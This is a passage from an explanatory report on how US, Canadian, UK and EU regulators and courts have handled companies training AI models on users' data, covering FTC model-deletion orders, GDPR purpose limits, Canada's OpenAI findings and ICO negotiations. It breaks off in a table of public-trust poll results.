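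### New terms for old data

A company may try to rewrite its privacy promise before training on user data. The FTC first challenged this kind of change in 2004, in a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. According to the FTC's complaint, parents had given Gateway their names, addresses and phone numbers, along with their child's age and gender. The company's policy, under the heading "Our Promise of Privacy", stated that it did not sell, rent or lend this information.

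Gateway then changed the policy to allow sharing. The FTC (2004) alleged that the company gave parents no further notice and applied the change to information it already held. In the settlement, Gateway gave up the $4,600 it had earned by renting out the data.

The sum was trivial, but the legal theory was important because the FTC alleged that the retroactive change was unfair as well as deceptive. The injuries it listed included unwanted direct mail. Junk mail is a mild injury, so the FTC evidently did not require serious harm when a company had broken its promise. The order required Gateway to get opt-in consent before applying any material change to data it had already collected.

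An FTC order binds only the company it names. When Visa asked for assurance that the opt-in standard in the Gateway order would not extend to financial companies, the FTC replied that the order did not interpret or alter the separate privacy law for that industry.

The FTC used the theory again in 2023 against 1Health, a genetic-testing company. The Record's *FTC says it will go after companies that ‘quietly’ change privacy policies* reports that 1Health allegedly widened the range of third parties with which it could share customers' data, including data it already had, without notifying customers or getting their consent. The settlement required 1Health to instruct its contract laboratories to destroy DNA samples they had stored for more than 180 days.

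In February 2024 FTC staff extended the warning to AI companies in a blog post. They wrote that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to start training AI on its customers' data and tell them only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. They also wrote, more broadly, that a company can't "unilaterally renege" on its privacy commitments once it has the data. If only secret changes are unlawful, a company that emails all its customers is probably safe, but if the broader statement is right, it would need their agreement, as Gateway did.

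A blog post has no legal force, and none of the recent AI cases that DiResta reviews rests on this theory. Both versions depend on an earlier promise. If a company's old terms already allowed it to use data to improve its services, it can argue that adding an explicit mention of AI broke no commitment. Google could make a similar argument about its 2026 change to search history.

### Orders to destroy the model

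When a company has trained a model on misused data, an order to delete only the data leaves it with most of the benefit, because the model still works. Model deletion is meant to take that benefit away. It is also called algorithmic disgorgement, after the practice of making wrongdoers hand over the profits of their wrongdoing.

The FTC first used algorithm deletion as a remedy in 2019, against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy accused of deceiving Facebook users to collect their data. It ordered the company to delete the data and any algorithms or equations derived even partly from it. Cambridge Analytica was already bankrupt, so the order didn't disrupt a working business. Everalbum was still selling face recognition when the FTC used the same remedy against it two years later.

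The next order, in 2022, concerned WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The app recorded children's food, activity and weight. According to the FTC, the companies collected this data from children under 13 without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. The sign-up process allegedly encouraged younger children to claim they were over 13, and hundreds later changed their birth dates to show they were younger. The companies also allegedly kept the data indefinitely unless a parent asked them to delete it.

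This was the first use of model deletion in a COPPA case, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. Because COPPA carries penalties, WW and Kurbo also had to pay $1.5 million. The FTC did not identify specific models in its announcement, so it is unclear how much the companies had to destroy.

#### What compliance involves

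*FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), a newsletter article from the law firm Wiley, sets out the terms of the order against WW and Kurbo. The companies had 30 days to destroy data from accounts for which parents had not received direct notice and given consent. They had 90 days to destroy any "Affected Work Product", which the order defined as models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with children's data from the Kurbo programme. They then had to confirm the destruction in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. They also had to tell the FTC how they had notified parents and how many accounts they had contacted, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022).

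Ninety days is a short time for a company with poor records. If the voice-notes company received such an order, its engineers would first have to work out which training runs had used the recordings, then list the models those runs produced, all the later versions fine-tuned from them, and every backup. The call centres may have their own copies. The phrase "in part" could well also cover a model that never trained on a recording but learned from transcripts produced by a model the company had to delete.

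Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, lawyers who wrote about the WW settlement in 2022, noted that one dataset often goes into several models and that one model's output often becomes another's input. They advised companies to record what data trained each important model, partly so that they could prove which models did not depend on improperly obtained data. They also advised companies to plan how they would keep operating if a regulator ordered them to destroy a model.

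The FTC depends heavily on the sworn statement. The threat of a perjury charge should discourage lying, but an executive can honestly swear to an incomplete list if the engineers' records are incomplete.

#### Wider orders

The FTC later used model deletion in cases against Ring, the education platform Edmodo, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid and the security company Avast, according to law professor Margot Kaminski's 2025 review for Jotwell. The 2024 order against Rite Aid, which the FTC accused of using face recognition unfairly in its shops, was the broadest. Rite Aid had to delete its own models and instruct third parties that had received its data to delete any models they had trained on it.

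Kaminski notes that model deletion has barely come up in contested litigation. Gesser and his co-authors explain that settlements make deletion easier to obtain, because the FTC can often get companies to agree to terms that a court might not have ordered. A company that would rather lose a model than spend years in court has little reason to test the limits of the FTC's authority.

### Is deletion proportionate?

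In *The Deletion Remedy*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that the remedy can be far out of proportion to the wrong. He calls it a "no bad bytes" rule because the whole model must be deleted if any of its data was unlawful, however little that data contributed. Suppose 20,000 of the four million recordings behind the call-centre model (0.5%) came from customers who had been promised that nobody would train on them. The model would probably work about as well without those recordings, but an order like WW's would destroy all of it. The mismatch could be much greater for a large language model, and Wilf-Townsend thinks neither the law nor the logic of disgorgement would support deleting one in such a case.

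He proposes that courts ask how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. Deletion might still be appropriate if that share was small, depending on how badly the company had behaved, how much hardship each side would suffer, and whether a less drastic remedy would work. His alternatives include filtering the model's output and making the model "unlearn" the data. Unlearning is less reliable than his proposal suggests, since supposedly forgotten material can return after small changes to a model's weights.

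Kaminski's main objection is that valuing the data would require courts to put a price on a loss of privacy, which they find very hard and which a deletion order avoids. Her point is a good one, although a rough estimate may often be enough. If the voice-notes company can retrain without the 20,000 recordings and get an equally accurate model, the recordings were worth little, and deletion would mean roughly one more training run and some delay. That is bearable for a small speech model, and the company would be at fault for the expense. For a leading chatbot, the same order could cost an enormous amount and interrupt a service that many people rely on.

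Christina Lee's criticism is more about whether the remedy fits the wrong. In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025), she argues that the FTC has been using one name for two remedies. The first applies to models built from unlawful data and is meant to stop the company from profiting. The second applies to models that harm people in use, whatever they were trained on, and is closer to a product recall. Rite Aid was accused of using a system that harmed people, but the order it received was directed at models trained on its data. Its face-recognition system came from an outside supplier and was not necessarily one of those models.

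Recalls also come in degrees, from warning labels and small repairs to stopping production and refunding buyers. Lee thinks AI remedies need similar variety.

She also points out that the company at fault may not own the model. For example, OkCupid gave the photos to Clarifai, which trained models on them. A deletion order would have harmed Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse, without affecting OkCupid. Clarifai's customers would also have lost the use of the models. The problem grows when many businesses have built products on one general-purpose model.

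These are good reasons to use deletion selectively, but they don't fully address the case for it as a deterrent. If the worst likely outcome of a first violation is an order not to deceive people again, a company can reasonably decide to train on the data without permission and apologise later. The prospect of losing the model makes that decision harder to justify, and a competitor's choice to ask for permission no longer looks like a mistake.

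Kaminski thinks both critics give this history too little weight. The FTC used deletion more often after it lost its main way of obtaining money in 2021, and she suggests that two commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, may have been building a replacement. Wilf-Townsend offers some legal support for that replacement, arguing that deletion isn't really disgorgement, because it controls future conduct and doesn't involve money, and that the *AMG* ruling therefore leaves it available.

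It is uncertain how well the threat of losing models deters companies. Advice from Gesser and his colleagues shows that some corporate lawyers took the threat seriously, which is probably how deterrence would begin. But Everalbum's business arm kept selling face recognition after losing its models, so the threat is weaker for a company that can replace its data cheaply.

### A less ambitious FTC in 2026

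The FTC may be moving away from model deletion. On 30 March 2026, the day it announced the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador told a privacy conference that people view deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures". Hughes and Whitford report that he also left "all options" open and said a remedy had to solve the problem (*US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, 2026). They note that the FTC required no deletion in the OkCupid settlement or in an earlier $10 million children's privacy settlement with Disney.

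Two settlements and a conference remark are limited evidence. OkCupid had no model to delete, which may partly explain the terms. However, the FTC did not require OkCupid to ask Clarifai to delete its models, although it could have, as it required Rite Aid to make such a request to the recipients of its data.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake product reviews, after concluding that the original complaint did not describe a violation of Section 5. That case was not about training data, but the White House's instruction covers all final orders, and a company under a deletion order could try the same argument.

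The FTC still pursues false claims about data and consent, but it seems less inclined to make companies destroy what they built with the data. DiResta describes its recent action against companies that sold an advertising service called Active Listening. The companies claimed that the service targeted people using conversations picked up by their smart devices, and that those people had agreed to it. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data and just resold lists of email addresses. The proposed orders require the companies to pay a total of $930,000.

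### Face recognition in Illinois and Texas

State law can fill part of the gap left by Section 5, most clearly for biometric data. A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to notify people in writing and get a written release before collecting their face geometry or voiceprints, even if the companies never promised anything about privacy. Individuals can sue, and the law sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, so they don't have to prove how much the loss of privacy harmed them.

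Facebook users in Illinois sued over a feature that suggested names for people in uploaded photos. They alleged that Facebook had created templates of their faces without the required consent. A judge approved a $650 million settlement in 2021.

Texas has a similar law that only its attorney general can enforce, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Meta, Facebook's parent company, agreed in 2024 to pay the state $1.4 billion over the same kind of feature, whereas Everalbum paid the FTC nothing. Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion in 2025, although that settlement also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing. Neither Meta nor Google admitted wrongdoing.

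The large sums come from multiplying a fixed amount by millions of people, and critics could fairly call them disproportionate too. The laws also cover only certain kinds of data. The woman with the clinic note might have a claim in Illinois if the voice-notes company had extracted a voiceprint from her recording, but probably not if it had trained only on the words.

### Wiretap claims and why judges dismiss cases

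People without a biometric claim often turn to older laws against eavesdropping. California's wiretap law forbids a third party from secretly listening to a private communication. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies*, a customer sued ConverseNow, whose AI assistant answers restaurants' phones. If the assistant was merely the restaurant's tool, like an answering machine, no third party was listening. In August 2025 a federal court let the case proceed because ConverseNow allegedly also used the calls for its own commercial purposes, including improving its system. WilmerHale's *Year in Review* includes the case in its survey of AI privacy litigation in 2025.

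The secondary purpose is therefore why the court let the case continue. The court found the allegations plausible but has not decided whether ConverseNow broke the law. The argument is also harder to use against an app or chatbot that people address directly, because its operator is arguably a party to the conversation.

Other claims have failed earlier. In *Rodriguez v. ByteDance*, a judge dismissed wiretap claims because the allegation that the company had trained AI on personal data was too speculative. Users have difficulty providing more concrete facts because they usually need the company's records to show what it trained on, and they can't demand those records until their case has survived a motion to dismiss. A leak or a regulator's findings may be the only way around this.

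In *Small v. OpenAI*, the plaintiff alleged that the company had exploited the "cognitive labor" in users' chats without paying for it. The judge dismissed the case because the complaint didn't fit any recognised legal claim. None of these rulings, including the jurisdictional one that ended the suit against Clarifai, established that training on users' data is lawful.

A company's own terms can be another obstacle, because its main defence may be small print that ordinary users would not notice. In August 2026 OpenAI asked a California judge to throw out a suit by a ChatGPT user who alleges that it disclosed her queries to Meta and Google. OpenAI argued that she had consented to terms and a privacy policy that allowed it to disclose users' prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

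### The 2026 suits against OpenAI

That defence is likely to matter in a proposed class action that two ChatGPT users filed in September 2026. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI misled users about their privacy, because people at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent.

The suit followed Cox's (2026) *Inside 'Project Lily'*, which drew on leaked documents to describe how hundreds of contractors read real conversations and rate ChatGPT's replies, partly to make the chatbot less prone to flattery. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that the contractors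 can also see a summary of what the chatbot remembers about the user, which sometimes indicates roughly where the person lives. Constantin adds that OpenAI did not answer when Cox asked where it had told users about human review, and pointed to a help page only after the article appeared.

The reporting supports the claim that outsiders read chats, but that doesn't establish whether OpenAI deceived anyone. To decide that, the court will probably have to consider whether the help page and terms were enough to inform a reasonable user.

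A second proposed class action, filed on 13 October on behalf of two children in Hawaii, aged 12 and 16, challenges the terms themselves. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI collected sensitive information from the two children and millions of others, built profiles of them and trained its models on the data. It also alleges that a child could open an account just by giving a name, claiming to be at least 13 and clicking "Continue".

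COPPA doesn't cover the older child and doesn't let private individuals sue, so the plaintiffs rely on California law. One provision they cite prevents minors from making contracts about personal property not in their immediate possession or control. Under another, a child's claim to have a parent's consent doesn't count as consent. If the court agrees that these provisions void OpenAI's terms, the company could not use the terms to prove consent or to send the case to private arbitration. The plaintiffs acknowledge that nobody has previously asked a California court to apply these laws to an AI company.

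The plaintiffs also want a share of OpenAI itself, or its cash value, in proportion to the tokens each child contributed. They argue by analogy in the complaint that someone whose stolen grapes were made into wine should receive the value of the wine. The idea has some precedent. In 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave people whose photos Clearview AI had collected from the internet a 23% stake in that company. But Clearview built its whole business on such photos, while children's chats are one of many inputs to ChatGPT. The plaintiffs would also face the valuation problem that Wilf-Townsend and Kaminski disagree about. Token counts are a poor measure of value, since a thousand words of homework may be worth less to a developer than a thousand words that expose a failure. OpenAI had not filed an answer when Bot Mutiny described the case the next day.

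On 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about the safety of its products. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe a secondary claim that OpenAI collected and used children's data without proper consent and did too little to find out which users were children. Montana's suit includes claims under the state's privacy law. Florida sued on similar grounds in June, so courts in nine states may have to decide many of the same questions and could reach different answers.

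## Purpose limits in Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union

The FTC has little to enforce against an American company that promises its customers nothing about their data. In Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union, the same company would have to justify each use of personal data, whatever its privacy policy promised. Regulators there can therefore examine AI training on personal data as well as any promises about it.

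The EU's main privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. Under the purpose limitation rule in Article 5(1)(b), a company must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. Violations can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

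A new purpose can differ from the original one and still be compatible with it. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors a company must consider if it wants to reuse data without asking for consent: the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for people, and the safeguards. A 2025 British law moved the UK's version of the test to another article but kept the five factors.

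### The voice-notes app under the five-factor test

Suppose the voice-notes company told its European customers that it would store, play back and transcribe their recordings, but did not mention training models. It now wants to use the recordings either to improve the app's transcription or to build the speech model for call centres.

| Factor | Improving the app's transcription | Speech model for call centres |
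|---|---|---|
| Link between purposes | Close, because customers already use the app to transcribe notes | Thin, because the two uses share a technology and little else |
| Context | A customer might expect some improvement work, though she treats the app as a private notebook | She has no dealings with call centres and would not expect to supply their software |
| Nature of the data | Some notes reveal health or family matters | The same notes, with the same problem |
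| Consequences | A reviewer may hear a note, but the model stays with the company | A reviewer may hear a note, and the company loses control of a model that may retain traces of it |
| Safeguards | The company can unlink accounts, remove names and restrict who listens | The same steps help, but the company can't easily recall a model it has sold |

The GDPR does not weight these factors, so a lot depends on judgement. Using ordinary notes to improve the app's transcription would probably pass, provided the company told customers first, as the GDPR requires for any new purpose. The call-centre model would probably fail on the first two factors, and better filtering would not fix either failure.

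A company could blur the difference by training a single model that it both uses in the app and sells. It could then argue that all the training served transcription. A regulator would have to work out how much training the app needed, and engineers could disagree about that in good faith.

The clinic note is harder to use lawfully than a shopping list because it reveals information about the speaker's health. Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of health data and several other sensitive kinds of data unless an exception applies, the obvious one being explicit consent. In *Mind the gap*, a comparison of British and EU guidance, the lawyer Jameson finds that none of the exceptions applies neatly to developing models. The company can't easily exclude the health data either, since it would have to analyse every recording to find out which ones mention test results.

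The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, has offered developers some relief, but only for web scraping. Jameson explains that under its 2026 draft guidelines, sensitive data collected by accident may be exempt from the ban, case by case, if four conditions are met. One condition is that the activity resembles that of a search engine, and a private notebook does not meet it.

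The GDPR treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if the company takes suitable precautions, so a developer might also try to avoid the purpose limit by describing all its training as research. Quebec's privacy law has a research exception too, but the Canadian regulators found that OpenAI had not established that its training qualified.

### Legitimate interests and the right to object

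Chatbot companies can avoid the compatibility test by listing training among their purposes from the start. They still need a lawful basis, and for commercial training the realistic choices are usually consent and legitimate interests. Developers tend to prefer legitimate interests because it lets them train without first asking users for permission.

The legitimate-interests test has three steps. The company must identify a specific and lawful interest, show that it needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and check that people's interests and rights do not override it. An interest in making a speech model more accurate would easily pass the first step. The voice-notes company would have to explain at the second step why recordings from volunteers, or from customers who had agreed, would not be enough. The third step depends on how sensitive the notes are, what customers reasonably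 expect and how easily they can refuse.

The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), accepts legitimate interests as the only workable legal basis for web scraping. HCR Law's *ICO guidance on generative AI* explains that alternatives such as consent are unrealistic for scraping. This is sensible, since a developer can't ask everyone who has ever posted on a forum, but it is much less persuasive for an app that can ask its customers directly.

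In May 2025, a higher regional court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis. The case was an urgent application about public posts, so it would be a weak precedent for private notes.

Article 21 gives people the right to object when a company uses their data on this basis. They must give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that outweigh those reasons. The woman with the clinic note would have a good case, but if she objected after the training run, she would have the same problem as someone who opts out late.

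### Opinion 28/2024 and models trained unlawfully

In December 2024, at the request of Ireland's regulator, the EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 on how the GDPR applies to AI models. The opinion kept the three-step test and suggested ways for a company to improve its position, such as letting people refuse without giving reasons and waiting a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it to give them time to do so. The board also warned that meeting the duty to inform people about a use does not by itself mean that they expect it. A sentence in the voice-notes app's terms would therefore not be enough to show that customers expected the training.

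The board then considered what should happen to a model after unlawful training. It distinguished three situations, which for the speech model would be:

- The voice-notes company runs the model itself, and the model still contains personal data. Regulators must decide case by case whether the original violation makes the later use unlawful.
- A call centre runs a model that still contains personal data. It should make appropriate checks before using it, for instance on where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a violation.
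- The company makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. The GDPR then no longer covers the running of the model itself, and the original violation does not affect later use.

A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting someone's data out of it, whether by a deliberate attack or an ordinary question, is insignificant given all the methods that people are reasonably likely to use. A large language model that memorises passages would have trouble meeting this standard. A small speech model is more likely to meet it, though it can also retain traces of the voices in its training data.

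The third situation matches Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's worry about an insurer that obtains a hospital's model. A developer could misuse data, produce an anonymous model and sell it to buyers who would not be liable under the GDPR. The developer would still be liable for the training. Regulators can fine the developer and, if proportionate, order it to erase the dataset or even the model, which is the European counterpart of model deletion in the United States.

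In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests for AI, with an unconditional right to object. The proposal would also create an exception for sensitive data that remains in training sets despite efforts to remove it, which would largely solve the Article 9 problem. The amendment had evidently not taken effect by October 2026, when Jameson still described that problem as unsolved. If it does take effect, companies will find it easier to defend training by default, but people will have a stronger right to object than they do now.

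### Canada's findings on ChatGPT conversations

The most detailed official examination of training on chats comes from Canada. *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports the results of a three-year investigation by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The findings concern GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began. OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, before the regulators published their findings in May 2026.

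Much of the investigation was about web scraping, which supplied more than 99% of the data for the first stage of training. The regulators found the scraping too broad. OpenAI used chats later, in fine-tuning, to make answers more relevant, accurate and safe.

The four offices accepted this use of chats as proportionate, largely because of OpenAI's precautions. OpenAI unlinked and filtered the conversations, used only a small subset of them, and told its reviewers to leave out anything that might be personal information. Account holders could also opt out. The filter missed a lot, including people's opinions and characteristics, but the offices thought the measures together had significantly reduced the risk.

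#### Why three offices wanted express consent

A company with a proportionate reason to use data may still need consent. Under the federal, British Columbia and Alberta laws, it generally needs express consent if the information is sensitive, if people would not reasonably expect the use, or if a meaningful risk of significant harm remains. Otherwise it may be able to rely on implied consent, which it infers from what people do.

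OpenAI argued that its users had given implied consent by choosing to type personal information into ChatGPT. It pointed out that they had seen a notice that "chats may be reviewed and used to train our models", and that most had clicked a button to continue. Its privacy policy and help pages gave more detail.

The regulators tried the product themselves and found that people creating an account saw the notice only once. People using the website without an account saw it after receiving an answer to their first question, by which time they might already have described their symptoms. The three offices concluded that OpenAI should have obtained express consent, because some chats were sensitive and many users did not know about the training or understand what it involved.

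OpenAI also reported that by October 2023 only a "negligible number" of its Canadian users had opted out. This could mean that hardly anyone minded, but the regulators gave three reasons to doubt it:

1. People who did not expect their chats to be used for training were unlikely to look for a way to prevent it.
2. Until April 2024, anyone who opted out in the account settings also lost her chat history. The regulators called this a "deceptive design pattern", though users could avoid it by filling in a separate form.
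3. Some people using ChatGPT without an account on a phone's web browser did not have the setting at all until OpenAI fixed the problem in November 2025.

The second reason would also apply to Google's search history settings of summer 2026, which similarly tied training to saved history.

#### Quebec and the private default

Quebec's regulator took a different approach because its law relies more on informing people when a company collects data directly from them. It at first considered OpenAI's notices inadequate for everyone. It cleared the company with respect to account holders and app users only after OpenAI showed it another notice that those users had seen.

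Since September 2023, Quebec has also required any technology service with privacy settings to use the most private option by default. OpenAI had turned ChatGPT's training setting on by default. The regulator found that this broke the law even for users who had received proper notice.

OpenAI disputed this. It argued that training was compatible with the original purpose, and Quebec's law lets a company use information for a compatible secondary purpose without new consent. It also argued that users had taken a positive step by clicking "Continue", and that a rule about confidentiality settings covers who can see information, not how the company uses it internally.

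The regulator replied that the rule on defaults applies when a company collects data, before any exception for later uses can apply. OpenAI's reading could leave data used for a secondary purpose less protected than data used for the primary one, and the legislature is unlikely to have intended that. Clicking "Continue" let people choose only whether to use ChatGPT, but the law was meant to let them choose the setting. The regulator added that training was not purely internal, because a model might reveal parts of one user's chats to another.

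#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings but made changes during the investigation and promised more. The main ones for chats are:

- **A better filter.** OpenAI built a tool that masks names, phone numbers and other identifiers before it trains on chats. On a public set of artificial examples, the tool found 98–99% of personal details after some practice on similar material, with a false positive rate of 3–6%.
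- **A separate opt-out.** Users can refuse training and keep their history, or use temporary chats that OpenAI does not train on.
- **An earlier warning.** OpenAI promised to show people without an account the notice about training before their first question, within three months of the findings.
- **Publicity.** It agreed to publish and promote a Canadian blog post about its privacy practices, and to report to the regulators every quarter until it had met all its commitments.

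The filter results come from OpenAI's own tests, and real chats are messier than artificial examples. The filter is also meant to break the link between a person and a statement, so it might remove the sister's name from a typed version of the clinic note but leave the test result.

The four offices drew different conclusions from these changes. The federal office declared the matter conditionally resolved and accepted that OpenAI could rely on implied consent for future models. British Columbia and Alberta welcomed the new measures but made no finding on whether these solved the problem with chats, because both offices considered the models' scraped training data unlawful in any case. Quebec left the consent issue unresolved and recommended that OpenAI turn training off by default, which the company had not done for consumer accounts by July.

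The federal office accepted implied consent partly because of the new safeguards, and partly because far more people now use generative AI and are likely to know something about training. The first reason is good, but the second means that OpenAI trained on chats without valid consent while the practice was new, and that the practice then became easier to justify because people had heard about it. Diamantis's objection that companies can gradually shift expectations seems to apply to this kind of law too. A regulator can't ignore changing expectations forever, but knowing in general that chatbots learn from chats is different from agreeing that a particular company may use a particular conversation.

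### The UK's negotiated changes

The ICO has mostly worked through private discussions. *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026) reports that its discussions with Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta led to clearer information, better security and pauses in the use of data until the companies could meet their legal obligations. The ICO did not say which company made which changes.

In September 2024 LinkedIn suspended training on UK members' data after the ICO raised concerns, and it resumed when it expanded its AI training in 2025. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train on British users' public posts. It resumed the plan that September with a simpler objection form and more time to object, though the ICO stressed that it had not approved the plan. In both cases users got a delay and an easier way to refuse, but the companies could still use their data by default.

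The ICO estimates that 18 million people in the UK use AI and counts them as the beneficiaries of its work. We can infer little from that figure about how many people had data in the products that changed.

In 2025 the ICO began a larger programme covering 11 developers of large general-purpose models. It chose them based on their UK market share, the risk that they would break the rules and their use of higher-risk training data, as Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that ten of them had made or promised changes: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. It had paused discussions with the eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into the company's chatbot, Grok.

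The changes are broadly clearer explanations, stronger ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher checks on safeguards. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives two examples. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for non-users to explain the different purposes for which it processes personal data while developing models. Apple promised to add the purposes of its training, its safety measures and its exclusion filters to its privacy documents and its legitimate-interests assessment.

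These are useful changes to paperwork. Anthropic's concerns people who do not use Claude, so it will not help Claude users with their chats. Neither example involves a new default or a deadline for deleting data. The other eight companies may have agreed to more, but the public has not seen their commitments and cannot check them. For now, people depend on the ICO, which says it is monitoring progress.

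### Ireland, Italy and the power to stop

Regulators in the EU have sometimes acted much faster. In 2024 the social network X began using European users' public posts to train xAI's Grok. X turned this on by default, and many people learned of it only when they noticed a setting in July. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X because the company's European base is in Dublin, went to the Irish High Court in August to stop the practice.

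X called the requested order unwarranted and overbroad, but within days it agreed to suspend its use of European posts gathered between 7 May and 1 August. It made that undertaking permanent in September, and the case ended without a ruling or a fine. The regulator's announcement covered the posts but did not mention destroying any model X had already trained on them. In April 2025 the Commission opened a formal inquiry into whether training Grok on public posts had been lawful. The UK has a separate Grok investigation, which *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) describes as covering the processing of personal data in relation to Grok and the chatbot's potential to generate harmful sexualised images and videos.

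Italy's regulator, the Garante, acted even earlier, ordering OpenAI at the end of March 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy and restored it about four weeks later with a fuller privacy notice, an age check and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. That April, OpenAI also introduced a setting for turning off chat history and training, so the pressure may have benefited people outside Italy too.

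In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, finding among other things that it had trained ChatGPT on users' data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. It also ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign about how ChatGPT uses data and how people can object. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times what it had earned in Italy during the relevant period. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. Italian users can still refuse the use of their data, a right OpenAI gave them in 2023.

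### Negotiation compared with fines

Negotiation was fast in only some of these cases, despite its reputation for speed. The Canadian investigation lasted three years, and the UK secured its ten commitments after what Stan describes as two years of scrutiny. Italy took nearly two years to impose a fine, which was later overturned. Results came quickly when a regulator could credibly threaten to stop the use of data at once, as in Dublin and in Italy's original order. LinkedIn's suspension in the UK was also quick and involved neither a court nor a fine.

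Regulators' speed matters more for training than for most privacy violations. If a regulator takes three years to reach a finding, the company may have already replaced the model and will have had three more years of chats to train on. When the Canadian offices recommended that OpenAI untrain its models or demonstrate why it couldn't, OpenAI had already retired the two models in question and confirmed that it had not built its current ones on top of them.

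Regulators can negotiate an outcome with a company and still publish the details. Canada's regulators published their evidence, OpenAI's arguments, the wording of the notices and a dated list of commitments. A journalist can use that list to check whether OpenAI moved its warning ahead of the first question. The UK named ten companies but gave much less detail about their commitments. For a user who wants to know what happened to her conversations, the Canadian findings are more useful than any of the fines.

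Users gained the most from changes to the products: the form for objecting, the opt-out that no longer deletes history, and the pause at X. The €15 million fine added nothing to these. Fines are meant to influence companies' future conduct, but this one was small for OpenAI, which investors valued at $300 billion a few months later. Penalties closer to the GDPR's maximum might have more effect. None of the four countries' actions described here forced a company to destroy a model.

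The regulators have practical reasons for preferring discussion. Canada's federal office can only make recommendations, and must go to court to enforce them if a company doesn't agree. It also described its approach as balancing privacy with businesses' need to use personal information. The ICO can fine companies, but it is under pressure to help the economy grow. In January 2026 ministers asked it for a plan to enable "safe AI-powered innovation", and the ICO (2026) promised more regulatory certainty for businesses and more trust among consumers.

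In *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people*, Almond (2024) wrote on behalf of the ICO that developers' serious lack of transparency about training data was damaging public trust in AI. He based this on more than 200 responses to a consultation. People who answer consultations usually care about the subject already, so the responses are weak evidence about the general public.

Developers also have reasons to negotiate. Negotiating lets them avoid a formal finding, keep their products available and, usually, continue training on user data by default. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that privacy laws may not suit new technologies, and asked for "flexibility, common sense, and pragmatism" in applying them to scraped data. The federal office largely agreed, but the British Columbia and Alberta regulators replied that their statutes were too specific to allow that flexibility.

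The ICO has gone further than most in acknowledging that current training methods make it technically difficult to comply with UK data protection law, and it is raising the problem with the government. It is probably right about scraped data. But a chatbot company has no technical difficulty asking its own users before it trains on their conversations, so any new exemption for developers could reasonably exclude chats.

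## What surveys show about public trust in AI companies

Polls of the general population find that distrust of AI is very common, and they are a better guide to how common it is than the ICO's consultation. But people who tell a pollster they distrust AI could mean different things. A clinic patient might trust an app to transcribe her words correctly but doubt that the company will keep the recording private. Or she might trust the company but doubt that any regulator is checking.

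### Answers, companies, personal data and oversight

In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults separate questions about AI companies, personal data and government regulation. Two other American surveys asked about trust in what AI systems tell people. NORC surveyed 1,090 adults in November 2025 for its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), and Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,397 adults in March 2026 for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

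| Subject | What the pollster asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answers (NORC) | How much people trust "the information provided by AI" | 50% some or a lot, 50% not much or none |
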